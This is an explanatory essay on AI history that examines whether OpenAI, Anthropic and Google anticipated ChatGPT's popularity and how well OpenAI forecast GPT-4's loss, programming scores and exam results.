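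Developers could see this improvement almost two years before ChatGPT, but for much of that time few had access. Most had to join a waiting list, and OpenAI's employees had supplied the first names on it, so the early users were disproportionately people the staff already knew.

### Two accounts of the same model

Members of the team that built ChatGPT have said it was not much of an advance on what they already had. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for MIT Technology Review in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the models' technical abilities on standard benchmarks "don't actually differ substantially". Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. On an OpenAI podcast (OpenAI, 2025), the host, Andrew Mayne, recalled a meeting about the launch and said GPT-3.5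 had been out for months and ChatGPT looked like "the same thing" on their tests.

Researchers outside OpenAI had a very different impression. Fu and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT's abilities were "significantly beyond" what many language researchers and practitioners expected, because they had based their expectations on the original GPT-3. Fu and colleagues cited no survey, but they knew the field and wrote within days of the launch.

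The two accounts are compatible because the staff were comparing ChatGPT with other versions of GPT-3.5, while the surprised researchers were comparing it with the original GPT-3, from 2020. Many of those researchers may have had recent reason to think GPT-3 was still typical. In 2022 Meta released OPT, a free imitation of the original GPT-3, so anyone who relied on free models that year was using something close to the technology of 2020. Fu and colleagues report that many who tested OPT thought it was "just bad" next to text-davinci-002.

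Leike had made a similar point two days before ChatGPT's release. On 28 November 2022, he wrote that text-davinci-003 scored higher on human ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than the model underneath, as The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* reported. He could not have been adjusting his view to explain ChatGPT's popularity, but he was announcing a product and may have wanted to keep expectations modest.

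The staff's claim also needs some qualification. The chat model in the table above scored only 1.5 points higher than text-davinci-003, which supports Schulman. But developers got text-davinci-003 just two days before ChatGPT came out. Until then they had text-davinci-002, which scored about ten points lower on the same test. "Almost a year" is also a little too long, since the first GPT-3.5 models had been available for eight and a half months. Heaven's article describes the January 2022 InstructGPT as a version of GPT-3.5, which would make the date earlier, but Ouyang and colleagues say they built it from GPT-3.

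In these statements, the staff were explaining why ChatGPT did not seem new to them in November. Their reaction when GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022 matters most here, but there seems to be no public record of it. It is quite possible that some of them were startled by its reasoning or its code and had got used to it by the autumn. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in the same podcast that people who build models "so rapidly adapt to the capabilities" that they find it hard to see them as an outsider would. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven much the same. Someone who recalls GPT-3.5 as nothing special may therefore have expected its abilities or stopped noticing them.

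The way OpenAI released the model is ambiguous evidence. In March 2022, the company announced new features for inserting and editing text, and mentioned the two new models in passing as "the latest versions of GPT-3 and Codex". OpenAI may have considered them a modest upgrade, or it may have wanted to avoid telling competitors that it had trained a new model.

### What a developer could have worked out

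From mid-March 2022, an outsider with an OpenAI account could have learned most of what insiders knew about GPT-3.5's abilities. Training had ended at most about ten weeks earlier, so the staff had only a short head start with the finished model. The MMLU and HumanEval benchmarks were public, and anyone willing to pay for the queries could have run them on the model.

Some users noticed the difference at once. In the forum thread *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, which dates the release to 15 March, one person was "a little bit frightened" after a few minutes with the new version. In the thread *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* on OpenAI's own developer forum, another user found that the new text model wrote code almost exactly as Codex did. This similarity was an important clue that the two models shared a base trained on both text and code. The user thought it was a loophole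 that gave people without a Codex invitation the same results, and expected OpenAI to close it soon.

Others got more out of the models available to them. In August the developer Simon Willison linked to a demonstration of code-davinci-002 writing entire working games from descriptions in plain English (listed in *137 items tagged "openai"*). Fu's colleagues at the Allen Institute got the best results then known on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, by giving the same model complex examples of step-by-step reasoning. CodeT, a method in which the model also writes tests for its own programs, raised GPT-3.5's score on the HumanEval programming benchmark to 65.8%. None of these people had private information, and they probably did not judge ChatGPT against what models could do in 2020.

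But outsiders had to find out for themselves that there was something new to test. OpenAI had not yet made the name GPT-3.5 public, so a researcher who had dismissed GPT-3 had little reason to pay for what looked like another version of it. Even Fu and colleagues, who studied the models closely, dated the release of code-davinci-002 to between April and July, at least two weeks too late. They began writing on 8 December and published three days later, which suggests that most of the evidence was already available to anyone who looked for it. OpenAI had also published an index by then explaining how its models were related, which helped.

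Developers using the API could not test everything that people inside OpenAI could. The version of GPT-3.5 closest to ChatGPT, trained with full reinforcement learning from ratings, was not on the API until 28 November. Schulman told Heaven that OpenAI had been trying out earlier versions of the chatbot with a small group of testers for a few months. Those testers and the staff therefore had a much better idea of how it felt to use. Insiders also had GPT-4 from August, which gave them another reason to find GPT-3.5 unremarkable by the time the public saw it.

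## Did the labs expect ChatGPT to be popular?

OpenAI's staff expected ChatGPT to have a small audience. Before the launch, most guessed that it would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users, but it had a million within five days. Anthropic and Google had similar chatbots but kept them private, and both companies have said this was mainly because of the damage a release might do. Some people at those two companies had higher hopes for chatbots than OpenAI's staff did, but none seems to have made a numerical estimate of demand beforehand.

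### How OpenAI prepared

The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces the chatbot to WebGPT, a December 2021 project in which a model searched the internet and wrote answers in a conversational format. OpenAI's researchers then put a similar interface on GPT-3.5. Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the researchers at first wanted the chat format to improve their models, since a conversation gives constant feedback on the quality of the answers. When OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, hardly anyone took notice.

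OpenAI nearly dropped the project. It tried building chatbots for experts in particular professions instead, but lacked the right data to train them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes in February 2023 that "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison). Forbes reported that the company returned to the general chatbot in November 2022, after the specialised ones had failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a boom. Brockman told Kahn that the decision was a long shot and that he had not known whether it would work.

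Some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product, while others worried that a competitor would launch first. John Schulman and Sam Altman argued for an early release and got their way in mid-November. The team took the interface from a demonstration it had built for Bill Gates earlier in the year, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023).

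The team called the product a "low-key research preview", perhaps only to head off criticism. Liam Fedus, who worked on the model, told Heaven that they had not wanted to oversell it as a big advance. The team's practical preparations are better evidence of what it expected, since a company that expects many users has good reason to prepare for them.

OpenAI reportedly set up enough server capacity for 100,000 users. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman recalled that ChatGPT had launched on fairly inefficient code. The company's researchers already had faster versions, but engineers brought them into ChatGPT only once the site was having trouble. The login system could not handle the traffic either. The team also launched ChatGPT without saved conversations, although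 they thought people would probably want them.

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that he would not have released it just before a winter holiday if he had known it would be a big deal. He had planned to return after the break and see what people had done with it. A November 2023 Atlantic article, quoted in Willison (2023), reported that many OpenAI employees who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not realise the launch had happened.

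Kahn raises the more cynical possibility that OpenAI, which was seeking funding at the time, hoped the launch would impress investors. The company says the timing was a coincidence. Even if it was not, a company trying to impress investors would have wanted the site to stay up, and OpenAI took few of the precautions needed for heavy traffic.

In a more optimistic public statement on launch day, Altman wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think". This prediction was correct, but it was about a whole category of products, and he did not say when they would become popular or how many people would use them.

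### The bets

The most widely repeated evidence is a set of guesses that employees made shortly before the launch. The published accounts appeared roughly one and two years later. The Atlantic, citing one employee, reports that staff started a betting pool on the number of users in the first week and that the highest guess was 100,000. The Verge, which interviewed four people who worked on ChatGPT, describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, others replied that this was wildly optimistic.

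The two accounts differ on the highest guess. There may have been two contests, or the guess of a million may have been a passing comment that nobody counted as a bet. In both accounts, the usual guess was much too low. A million users is 20 to 100 times what most people in the Slack poll guessed.

Brockman's own prediction was "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes". Business Insider reports that he told his staff this the day before the launch, but its source, The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), leaves unclear whether he said it to the team over drinks that evening or to the newspaper's reporters the following year. If he said it to the reporters, it is a recollection, not a prediction from the time. The figure is also hard to compare with the other guesses because likes can't be converted into a number of users.

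These stories are second-hand, but there are good reasons to believe the gist of them. Hindsight bias would tend to make people remember their guesses as higher than they were, so it probably doesn't explain the low guesses in these stories. OpenAI benefits from the story of a surprise hit, but the crashed servers are evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

Members of the team gave similar accounts in early 2023, soon after the launch. Schulman told Heaven he had expected the chatbot to be intuitive and gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public. Fedus had thought it was unlikely to succeed because so many people had already tried to build a general-purpose chatbot. Sandhini Agarwal said the amount of use had surprised them all.

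In January 2023, Altman told an audience of investors that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", or about a tenth of what happened. For the first week, that would be about 100,000 users, which matches the highest bet in the Atlantic's account and is well above the typical guess in the Slack poll. Altman may have been more optimistic than his staff, or his memory of what he expected may have shifted towards the outcome in the six weeks after the launch.

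The team kept underestimating ChatGPT after its release. On OpenAI's podcast, Turley recalled wondering on the first day whether the dashboard that counted users was broken. On the second day he thought the chatbot might be a local craze among Japanese Reddit users. By the third he could see it spreading widely but was sure it would fade, and on the fourth he decided it would change the world. Andrew Mayne, the podcast's host, remembers Altman telling employees at the Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that interest would die down.

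Interest kept growing. Gergely writes in *Inside OpenAI* that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, while The Verge says that more than 30 million people had used it two months after the launch. The figures can't both be right if they count the same thing, but either is hundreds of times larger than the highest guess in the Slack poll's usual range. By late January OpenAI's executives had evidently stopped expecting the interest to fade, since the company was forecasting revenue of $200 million for 2023, up from just under $30 million for 2022, according to documents Kahn saw.

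### What the trials could show

OpenAI had tested the chatbot on outsiders, with discouraging results. Brockman told Stratechery that about 200 people tried it before the release and that the company had to pay them to use it. He gave this figure almost four years after the release, but he had made the same basic point in January 2023, when he told Kahn that testers had not taken to ChatGPT as OpenAI had hoped and were unsure what they were supposed to talk to it about.

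The Verge describes a trial with about 50 friends and relatives of the staff. Turley emailed each of them every day to ask how it was going. Fedus recalls that about 10% used the chatbot daily, although he was not certain of the figure. Two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

Other recollections are more positive. Schulman told Heaven that testers had liked the product, and Fedus said the private trial had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy it. A person can like a chatbot without finding many uses for it, so these statements do not necessarily contradict Brockman's. Brockman also told Stratechery that people who looked closely at the trials could see some signs of demand. Although the average tester showed little interest, a few could hardly stop using it.

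Even a careful analyst would have struggled to forecast demand from these trials. Ten per cent of 50 people is only five, so the true share of daily users among similar people could easily have been anywhere between 3% and 22%. Friends of the staff were also hardly typical of the public.

The trials also did not reproduce the way ChatGPT spread. OpenAI chose the testers, so the trials measured how many people kept using the chatbot once they had it, but not how many would seek it out. After the release, Schulman watched his Twitter feed fill up with screenshots of other people's conversations. These advertised the product and gave newcomers ideas for what to ask. People in a private trial saw few such examples, which may be one reason they did not know what to do with the chatbot.

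### Why insiders were hard to impress

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly asked the chatbot ten difficult questions the night before the launch and found only about half the answers acceptable. The best source is Mark Chen, who told the story on OpenAI's podcast in July 2025. Chen called it "very famous" inside the company, but he was recalling someone else's test and said only that "maybe" five answers had passed. He also said that staff were still deciding that night whether to launch. This is hard to reconcile with accounts that the company's leaders had decided two weeks earlier, though there may have been last-minute doubts.

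Sutskever could not have learned much about demand from his test in any case, because he chose hard questions, while many people wanted help with things like an email they had been putting off. A model that fails half of an expert's hardest questions may still write that email well.

Brockman explains the low expectations more generally. He told Stratechery that whenever OpenAI has a new model, staff quickly become attached to it, and "All we see is just flaws in the previous one." Some people had had access to GPT-4 for three months when ChatGPT came out, so the weaknesses of GPT-3.5 were more obvious to them than to new users. Two years later, Fedus still explained the low expectations by pointing out that ChatGPT "couldn't even do arithmetic".

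Brockman calls the popularity of GPT-3.5 "my prediction error". He says he was already sure that GPT-4 would change the world and saw ChatGPT mostly as a chance to test the servers and software before GPT-4's release in March. By this account, he correctly expected people to want a chatbot but overestimated how good the model would need to be.

This is a flattering way to describe the mistake, and Brockman was giving the interview to mark the launch of a new model. His low opinion of GPT-3.5 matches what he told journalists in early 2023. The idea that ChatGPT was a rehearsal is harder to confirm. When he spoke to Kahn less than two months after ChatGPT's launch, he described it as a last attempt to find a use for a product that testers had not embraced. The team may have had both motives, since The Verge confirms that they discussed waiting for GPT-4.

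Staff getting used to better models cannot be the whole explanation either, because the paid testers were also unenthusiastic, and they presumably did not have GPT-4 to compare ChatGPT with. OpenAI's employees therefore had two reasons to guess low. They were tired of GPT-3.5 themselves, and the outsiders they had shown it to were not using it much.

Anthropic provides a rough comparison, because its staff had a chatbot in 2022 and no better model to replace it. Perrigo's 2024 TIME article *Inside Anthropic* reports that the team who worked on the first Claude were "in awe" of it in the summer of 2022. This would be expected if insiders lose interest in a model mainly because they have moved on to the next one. But the report comes from interviews two years later, with employees who had good reason to remember their first product fondly.

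### Claude, LaMDA and Galactica

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, from March 2023, says the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo dates the decision to the summer, just after training finished. The company held Claude back because it thought that showing off a stronger model than any the public had seen could speed up AI development. It began releasing Claude in 2023, saying the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

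Perrigo writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, knew a release could bring the company "fame and fortune" but feared it would start a race to build more powerful systems. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei said that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He thought the world had probably gained a few months from the delay.

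If Amodei's account is accurate, he expected a release to have large effects when most people at OpenAI expected small ones. But he could have feared a race without expecting millions of people to use Claude, because a race only required a few rival companies to see what the model could do and spend more on their own models. Anthropic's statement of March 2023 mentions the risk of speeding up AI but not public demand. The references to lost fame and market share come from later interviews, given after chatbots had become popular.

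Anthropic's decision is still good evidence of caution, because a company with about 50 employees that was barely a year old would normally want customers. The later release of Claude is harder to interpret. It came once stronger models were public, as Anthropic's policy implied, but by then ChatGPT had also proved that people would use such a product.

Google had been developing its chatbot, LaMDA, for longer than OpenAI had been developing ChatGPT. In the summer of 2022 it fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had said that LaMDA was sentient and deserved legal protection as a person. The Computer History Museum's *LLM timeline* (2025) says that Google kept the system private out of caution. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, gave a similar reason after leaving the company. In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, he said that Google thought a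 lot about its reputation and tended to be conservative.

In December 2022, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity", since Google had already had LaMDA for a while. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had similar capabilities, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022). Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* reports that Dean added that Google risked more reputational damage than a small startup if its chatbot gave wrong information. An executive whose company had just been overtaken might well say this, but it fits Nemade's account and how Google handled LaMDA before ChatGPT existed.

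Two researchers at Google had expected much more. More than two years before ChatGPT's success, they had built a chatbot that they thought would change how people searched the internet and used computers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. Executives were reluctant to release it, partly because they feared for Google's search advertising business, which was worth over $200 billion. This fear is evidence that they took the possible demand quite seriously only if they thought people would chat instead of searching. They may just have worried that embarrassing answers would put off advertisers.

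Google then changed course quickly. The New York Times reports that Pichai decided within nine days to prepare a range of AI products immediately, and that Google's top lawyer had to persuade the company's review council to give up its usual caution. The council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, according to Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*.

LaMDA was no more accurate in mid-December than it had been in November, so Google's leaders must have changed their minds about something other than its accuracy. They had seen from ChatGPT how many people wanted a chatbot and how much business a competitor might take. This suggests that they had been cautious partly because they underestimated demand and so thought they had little to lose by waiting. But the quick reversal would also make sense if they had foreseen the demand and still preferred to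 let a smaller company take the first round of criticism.

In mid-November 2022 Meta put Galactica, a language model for scientists, online for anyone to try. Meta presented it as a tool for jobs such as summarising research and writing reference articles, and took the demonstration down after three days because people complained that it produced convincing but false scientific text. Meta had evidently expected researchers to find the model useful and had underestimated how they would react to its errors. The episode is weak evidence of how many people wanted a chatbot, because plenty of people tried Galactica and the complaints were about its output.

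OpenAI's team drew a gloomy lesson from it, telling The Verge that they expected the public to respond to ChatGPT with either indifference or contempt. ChatGPT also made things up, which Schulman says was the team's biggest concern before the launch, yet people were far more forgiving of ChatGPT than of Meta's model. The way the companies presented their models may have made a difference. Meta had offered its model as a scientific tool, whereas OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as an early demonstration with many limitations. Agarwal told Heaven that a search engine has to meet a very different standard from a playful chatbot.

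### Could anyone have predicted the demand?

Two Google researchers made the clearest bet on chatbots: Noam Shazeer, whose 2018 slides had called for a supercomputer, and Daniel De Freitas. They left the company in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which let people talk to chatbots playing fictional and famous characters. It opened to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. They gave up senior jobs at Google to do this, so they must have thought there was a good chance that the public would want to talk to a language model. But a startup can succeed with far fewer than 100 million users, and its founders may accept long odds.

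Within OpenAI, Schulman came closest to foreseeing ChatGPT's popularity. He argued against narrowing the chatbot to meetings, writing or coding, and pushed for an early release. He was right that a general chatbot would find an audience, though by his own account he did not expect one nearly so large. The unnamed colleague who suggested a million users was closer on the number, but somebody will usually guess high in a poll with many guesses, and nothing is known about this person's reasons or other predictions.

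In November 2022, there was evidence both for and against expecting ChatGPT to be popular. Image generators had just shown that the public would adopt generative AI if it was easy to use. Lemoine's claims about LaMDA had made national news, so people who had never used a language model had heard about talking to one. OpenAI also knew from its InstructGPT experiment that people strongly preferred models trained to follow instructions.

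But earlier chatbots had mostly disappointed people, and OpenAI's own demonstration at Build had failed to impress. Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 models since March, yet the company expected less than $30 million in revenue for the year. Low sales to developers were a poor guide to how many people would try a free website, however, because OpenAI had never offered those models to the general public.

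Most new consumer products attract few users, so 10,000 to 50,000 was a defensible estimate of the most likely number for a research demonstration with no advertising. But a handful of products attract millions, and the worse mistake was to dismiss a million as wildly optimistic. Given the image generators and the few testers who used ChatGPT all day, a forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of a million users at perhaps one in ten. That was enough to justify simple precautions, such as installing the faster code before the launch.

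Nobody seems to have had the evidence needed to forecast 100 million users with confidence. Three months after the launch, when the team could study how millions of people were using the chatbot, Jan Leike told Heaven that they still did not understand why it had spread so widely.

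## Did OpenAI know what GPT-4 would be able to do?

Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss and how often it would solve short programming problems. Both predictions were accurate, apart from one group of problems. The company published no advance forecast of the exam results that drew much attention at the launch. Several people who tried the model in 2022 remember being startled by it.

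### Forecasting the loss

Developers can find good settings for a small model by training it many times. That is too expensive for a model as large as GPT-4, so OpenAI built training software that was meant to behave predictably at every model size, and tested it by forecasting GPT-4's final loss. If the actual loss had been well above the forecast, the staff would have had reason to look for a fault.

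OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and measured their loss on internal code kept out of the training data. It fitted a scaling law to the results, including a constant for the loss that more compute cannot remove, and extended the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss. It made this prediction shortly after the main training run began, without using any of the run's partial results. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

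A forecast over such a long distance depends heavily on the constant. Suppose a small model has a loss of 2.70, of which 1.70 is the constant and the other 1.00 shrinks with compute, with an exponent of −0.05. With 10,000 times the compute, the loss falls to 2.33. A forecaster who left out the constant and extended a pure power law with the same starting slope would expect 2.28. That error of 0.05 is large enough to matter. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla's loss was only 0.06 lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on MMLU.

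OpenAI's staff had only recently learned to forecast this well. They had found and fixed bugs in the training system while working on GPT-3.5 earlier in 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI called GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict in advance, so the staff seem to have trained GPT-3.5 without a reliable forecast of even its loss.

### Forecasting the programming scores

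To predict something easier to interpret than the loss, OpenAI also made forecasts for HumanEval, the benchmark of short Python tasks. For these, the smaller models used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The researchers worked with the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass the tests. Larger models occasionally do worse on a particular problem, so the researchers averaged over a group of problems, P. They found that the results roughly followed this formula:

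−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC⁻ᵏ

C is the training compute, E_P is the average over the problems in the group, and α and k are positive constants that the researchers fitted to the smaller models. The logarithm of a pass rate below 100% is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. The left side is zero if the model solves every problem on every attempt, and it grows as the model fails more often. According to the formula, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the left side by the same fraction.

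Steady progress on this measure can make a great difference to a user. Suppose a small model solves a set of equally hard problems on 10% of its attempts, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the left side of the formula. The pass rate rises to 32% with 10 times the compute, 56% with 100 times, and 75% with 1,000 times. A programmer might find the first model useless and the last one quite helpful, although all four lie on the same smooth curve.

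The formula can't be used when a model never solves a problem, because zero has no logarithm. Very low pass rates are also hard to measure, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. The researchers therefore needed problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. They left the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems out of the forecasts. Those 15 were arguably the most interesting, because they could have shown whether GPT-4 would do things that smaller models could hardly do at all.

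The researchers sorted the other 149 problems into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them, and made a forecast for each group. Sorting by difficulty makes the forecasts easier to interpret, because the same average logarithm can correspond to different average pass rates. Two problems with pass rates of 100% and 1% have the same average logarithm as two with 10% each, but their average pass rate is about 50% rather than 10%. The possible difference is smaller when the problems in a group are about equally hard.

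OpenAI says it registered these forecasts before training ended, using only information available before training began. It published a graph for the third-easiest group of problems, where the forecast was very accurate. It said the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems, but it gave no figures for these groups.

OpenAI did not explain that miss or say how large it was. It may have mattered little in practice, because the measure is very sensitive to small differences in pass rate when a model is nearly perfect. If the researchers had forecast a pass rate of 99% and GPT-4 had achieved 97%, the left side of the formula would have been about three times the predicted value.

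### The scores OpenAI did not forecast

OpenAI's technical report contains no other forecasts of ability, including for MMLU, law, medicine or GPT-4's ability to interpret images. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict, and gave the example of a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The GPT-4 technical report's credits name two leaders for "capability prediction" and 16 people for "novel capability discovery", which presumably meant finding out what the model could do once it existed. OpenAI was still doing that work when it launched GPT-4, seven months after training ended. It wrote then, in a passage about images, that it was "constantly discovering new and exciting tasks" that the model could handle.

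OpenAI's staff may have had expectations that they did not publish. For instance, they had reason to think about biology because Bill Gates had challenged them to produce a model that could get top marks in an American high-school biology exam. They also included some of the practice questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, in GPT-4's pre-training text. They could hardly have been surprised that the model's score improved, though the rise was large, from GPT-3.5's 57.1% to 92.0%.

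The table shows a selection of the other results. OpenAI estimated the percentiles by comparing the models' scores with those of human test takers.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for American lawyers | 213 out of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 out of 400 (about 90th percentile) |
| LSAT, for admission to law school | 149 (about 40th percentile) | 163 (about 88th percentile) |
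| GRE verbal, for admission to graduate study | 154 out of 170 (about 63rd percentile) | 169 out of 170 (about 99th percentile) |
| GRE writing | 4 out of 6 (about 54th percentile) | 4 out of 6 (about 54th percentile) |
| Advanced Placement macroeconomics | 2 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Advanced Placement English language | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |
| Codeforces, a programming contest site | Rating of 260 (below 5th percentile) | Rating of 392 (below 5th percentile) |
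| LeetCode programming problems, easy | 12 out of 41 | 31 out of 41 |
| LeetCode programming problems, hard | 0 out of 45 | 3 out of 45 |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores changed by very different amounts even on closely related tests. GPT-4 reached about the top 1% on the verbal part of the GRE but scored the same as GPT-3.5 on the writing part. It doubled GPT-3.5's score on the AMC 12, a math contest for older high-school students, from 30 to 60 out of 150. On the easier AMC 10, it scored lower than GPT-3.5 and no better than a student would on average by guessing every answer.

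The HumanEval forecasts gave OpenAI good reason to expect that GPT-4 would write short functions more reliably, and its results on easy LeetCode problems fit that. But the forecasts didn't indicate that the model would still rank among the weakest competitors on Codeforces, where the problems require more planning.

The improvement was also less obvious in ordinary use than on exams. In OpenAI's blind comparison of answers to 5,214 user requests, people preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of the requests. The contractors in the InstructGPT experiment had preferred the tuned GPT-3 to the original 85% of the time. The two studies used different requests and different people, but the comparison suggests that casual users could have found the tuning of GPT-3, which was much cheaper, more noticeable than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

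Some machine learning experts questioned whether the exam scores overstated what GPT-4 could do, according to Kahn's Fortune article on the launch of GPT-4 (2023). With any such test, the model may have seen the questions in training. OpenAI found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of them, so the company rescored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

Even after building GPT-4, OpenAI's researchers gave only loose explanations for some of its gains. When Kahn asked how they had made it less prone to inventing facts, Ilya Sutskever answered, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Jakub Pachocki, who led the pre-training, said the model's larger size and additional training text seemed to be part of the reason. They may have known more than they told a journalist, since Sutskever said the company was keeping details from its competitors.

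Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, later said that it is one thing to predict a model's performance statistically and another to see that it can rhyme or do extremely well in biology tests, according to Customer Contact Week Digital's *OpenAI's CTO Breaks Down the Top 3 Unexpected Outcomes of ChatGPT's Launch*. She was speaking at a business conference, where expressing wonder at a product can help sell it. Still, her account matches the published forecasts, which covered loss and short programs but not rhyming or biology tests.

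### First encounters with the model

OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss soon after the training run began, but Greg Brockman says the model's importance became clear as soon as staff talked to it. He told Stratechery that he spent the first week after training ended "just feeling the reality of it". He was struck that he could ask the model any question and get a fairly sensible answer, and that it got the top mark in the biology exam. He was looking back after four years and may have merged his first impressions with what he learned later.

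GPT-4's ability to hold a conversation apparently surprised Brockman. TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025), a summary of an interview, dates this to 8 August 2022, when the staff were first tuning the model to follow instructions. Each of their training examples contained only one request and one answer, yet the model could keep track of a discussion over several turns. This reportedly convinced Brockman that chat would be the technology's most important use. If the story is true, OpenAI discovered one of GPT-4's most valuable abilities by accident. However, the summary is a weak source that puts GPT-3's release in the wrong year, so the details may be wrong here too.

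Nathan Labenz, an outsider who tested GPT-4 that autumn, thought some of OpenAI's staff were underrating it. His company, Waymark, makes video advertisements with AI and was an early OpenAI customer. He had access for about two months and gave up his other work to test the model. He gave this account in a November 2023 recording, which the 80,000 Hours podcast later included in an interview with him.

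Within days, Labenz would rather ask GPT-4 a medical question than visit a doctor. An OpenAI employee then called to ask his opinion of the model, including whether it might be useful in office work. Labenz concluded that even the staff "didn't quite have a handle on" how powerful it was. The questions are weak evidence of this, because interviewers who want honest feedback on a product try not to praise it first. The employee's reply to his enthusiasm is more informative. The employee told him that OpenAI had made many models and had thought some were a big deal, but customers hadn't seen the potential, so the staff did not know what it would take to break through.

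Labenz then joined the outside experts OpenAI had recruited to look for problems with GPT-4. One of them reported "No improvement over GPT-3" on some task. Labenz was sure the tester was using the model badly, and he often posted reworded prompts that got much better results. He thought few of the testers knew how to write good prompts. So even people using the finished model could disagree about whether it was any better than GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

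OpenAI had told the testers not to run benchmarks. Labenz got around this by entering individual benchmark questions by hand, which gave him a rough idea of how GPT-4 compared with published models. He judged it better than the average person at most tasks and close to expert level at routine professional work, but he saw no sign of original scientific insight. OpenAI's exam results later supported much of this assessment.

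Near the end of the two months, Labenz spoke to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard it was good but had not tried it. The board governed the company, so even people with access to unreleased models evidently did not always use them. Labenz admits that he has replayed this conversation so often that his memory of it may be distorted. OpenAI had also removed him from the testing programme after he discussed the model with people outside it, which might have affected his account, although he goes on to praise the company at length. He later accepted that he had seen the project very early, when the staff had hardly had time to use the model themselves.

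Brockman and the employee who interviewed Labenz may not have disagreed about the model, since Brockman was describing what it could do and the employee was unsure whether customers would care. Some at OpenAI may also have thought that outsiders were expecting too much. Kahn reports that in January 2023, when GPT-4 was five months old, Sam Altman said people were "begging to be disappointed and they will be". Altman was responding to rumours that GPT-4 would be an AGI, and he had good reason to lower expectations before the launch.

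Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI's main partner, Microsoft, said in a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast that he had spent a year trying to prove mathematically that models like GPT-3 could never reason. He had been impressed by a 2021 image generator that could draw an armchair in the shape of an avocado, but he thought GPT-3 was only imitating the web. When he had something to show, he met Bill Gates and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, and presented a problem that he believed no language model could solve. Gates, who had recently seen GPT-4, suggested trying it, and the model solved the problem immediately.

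The model's solution refuted Bubeck's claim about that problem, although solving one problem does not show that a model can reason in general. Bubeck had understood the mathematics of these models well enough to attempt a proof, so his surprise did not come from ignorance of how they worked. Lee, who had been at the meeting, heard Bubeck tell the story on the podcast and did not dispute it.

Lee recalls being sceptical at first as well. He hardly slept for about a week while he tested GPT-4, including on questions from the first two stages of the American medical licensing exam, and wrote a report of a couple of hundred pages. He thinks everyone with early access went through something similar. The tester who saw no improvement over GPT-3 is a counterexample, and there may have been others, because people who were unimpressed in 2022 have had little reason to talk about it since.

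### A forecast from public information

Stephen McAleese tried to predict GPT-4's performance from scaling laws and other public information, without access to the model. He published *GPT-4 Predictions* in February 2023, a month before the release.

McAleese guessed that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for one to six months. This gave a central estimate of 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about 18 times as many as were used to train GPT-3. He then used Hoffmann and colleagues' results as a guide to dividing that compute between parameters and text, and settled on 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3, and 4 trillion tokens, about 13 times as many.

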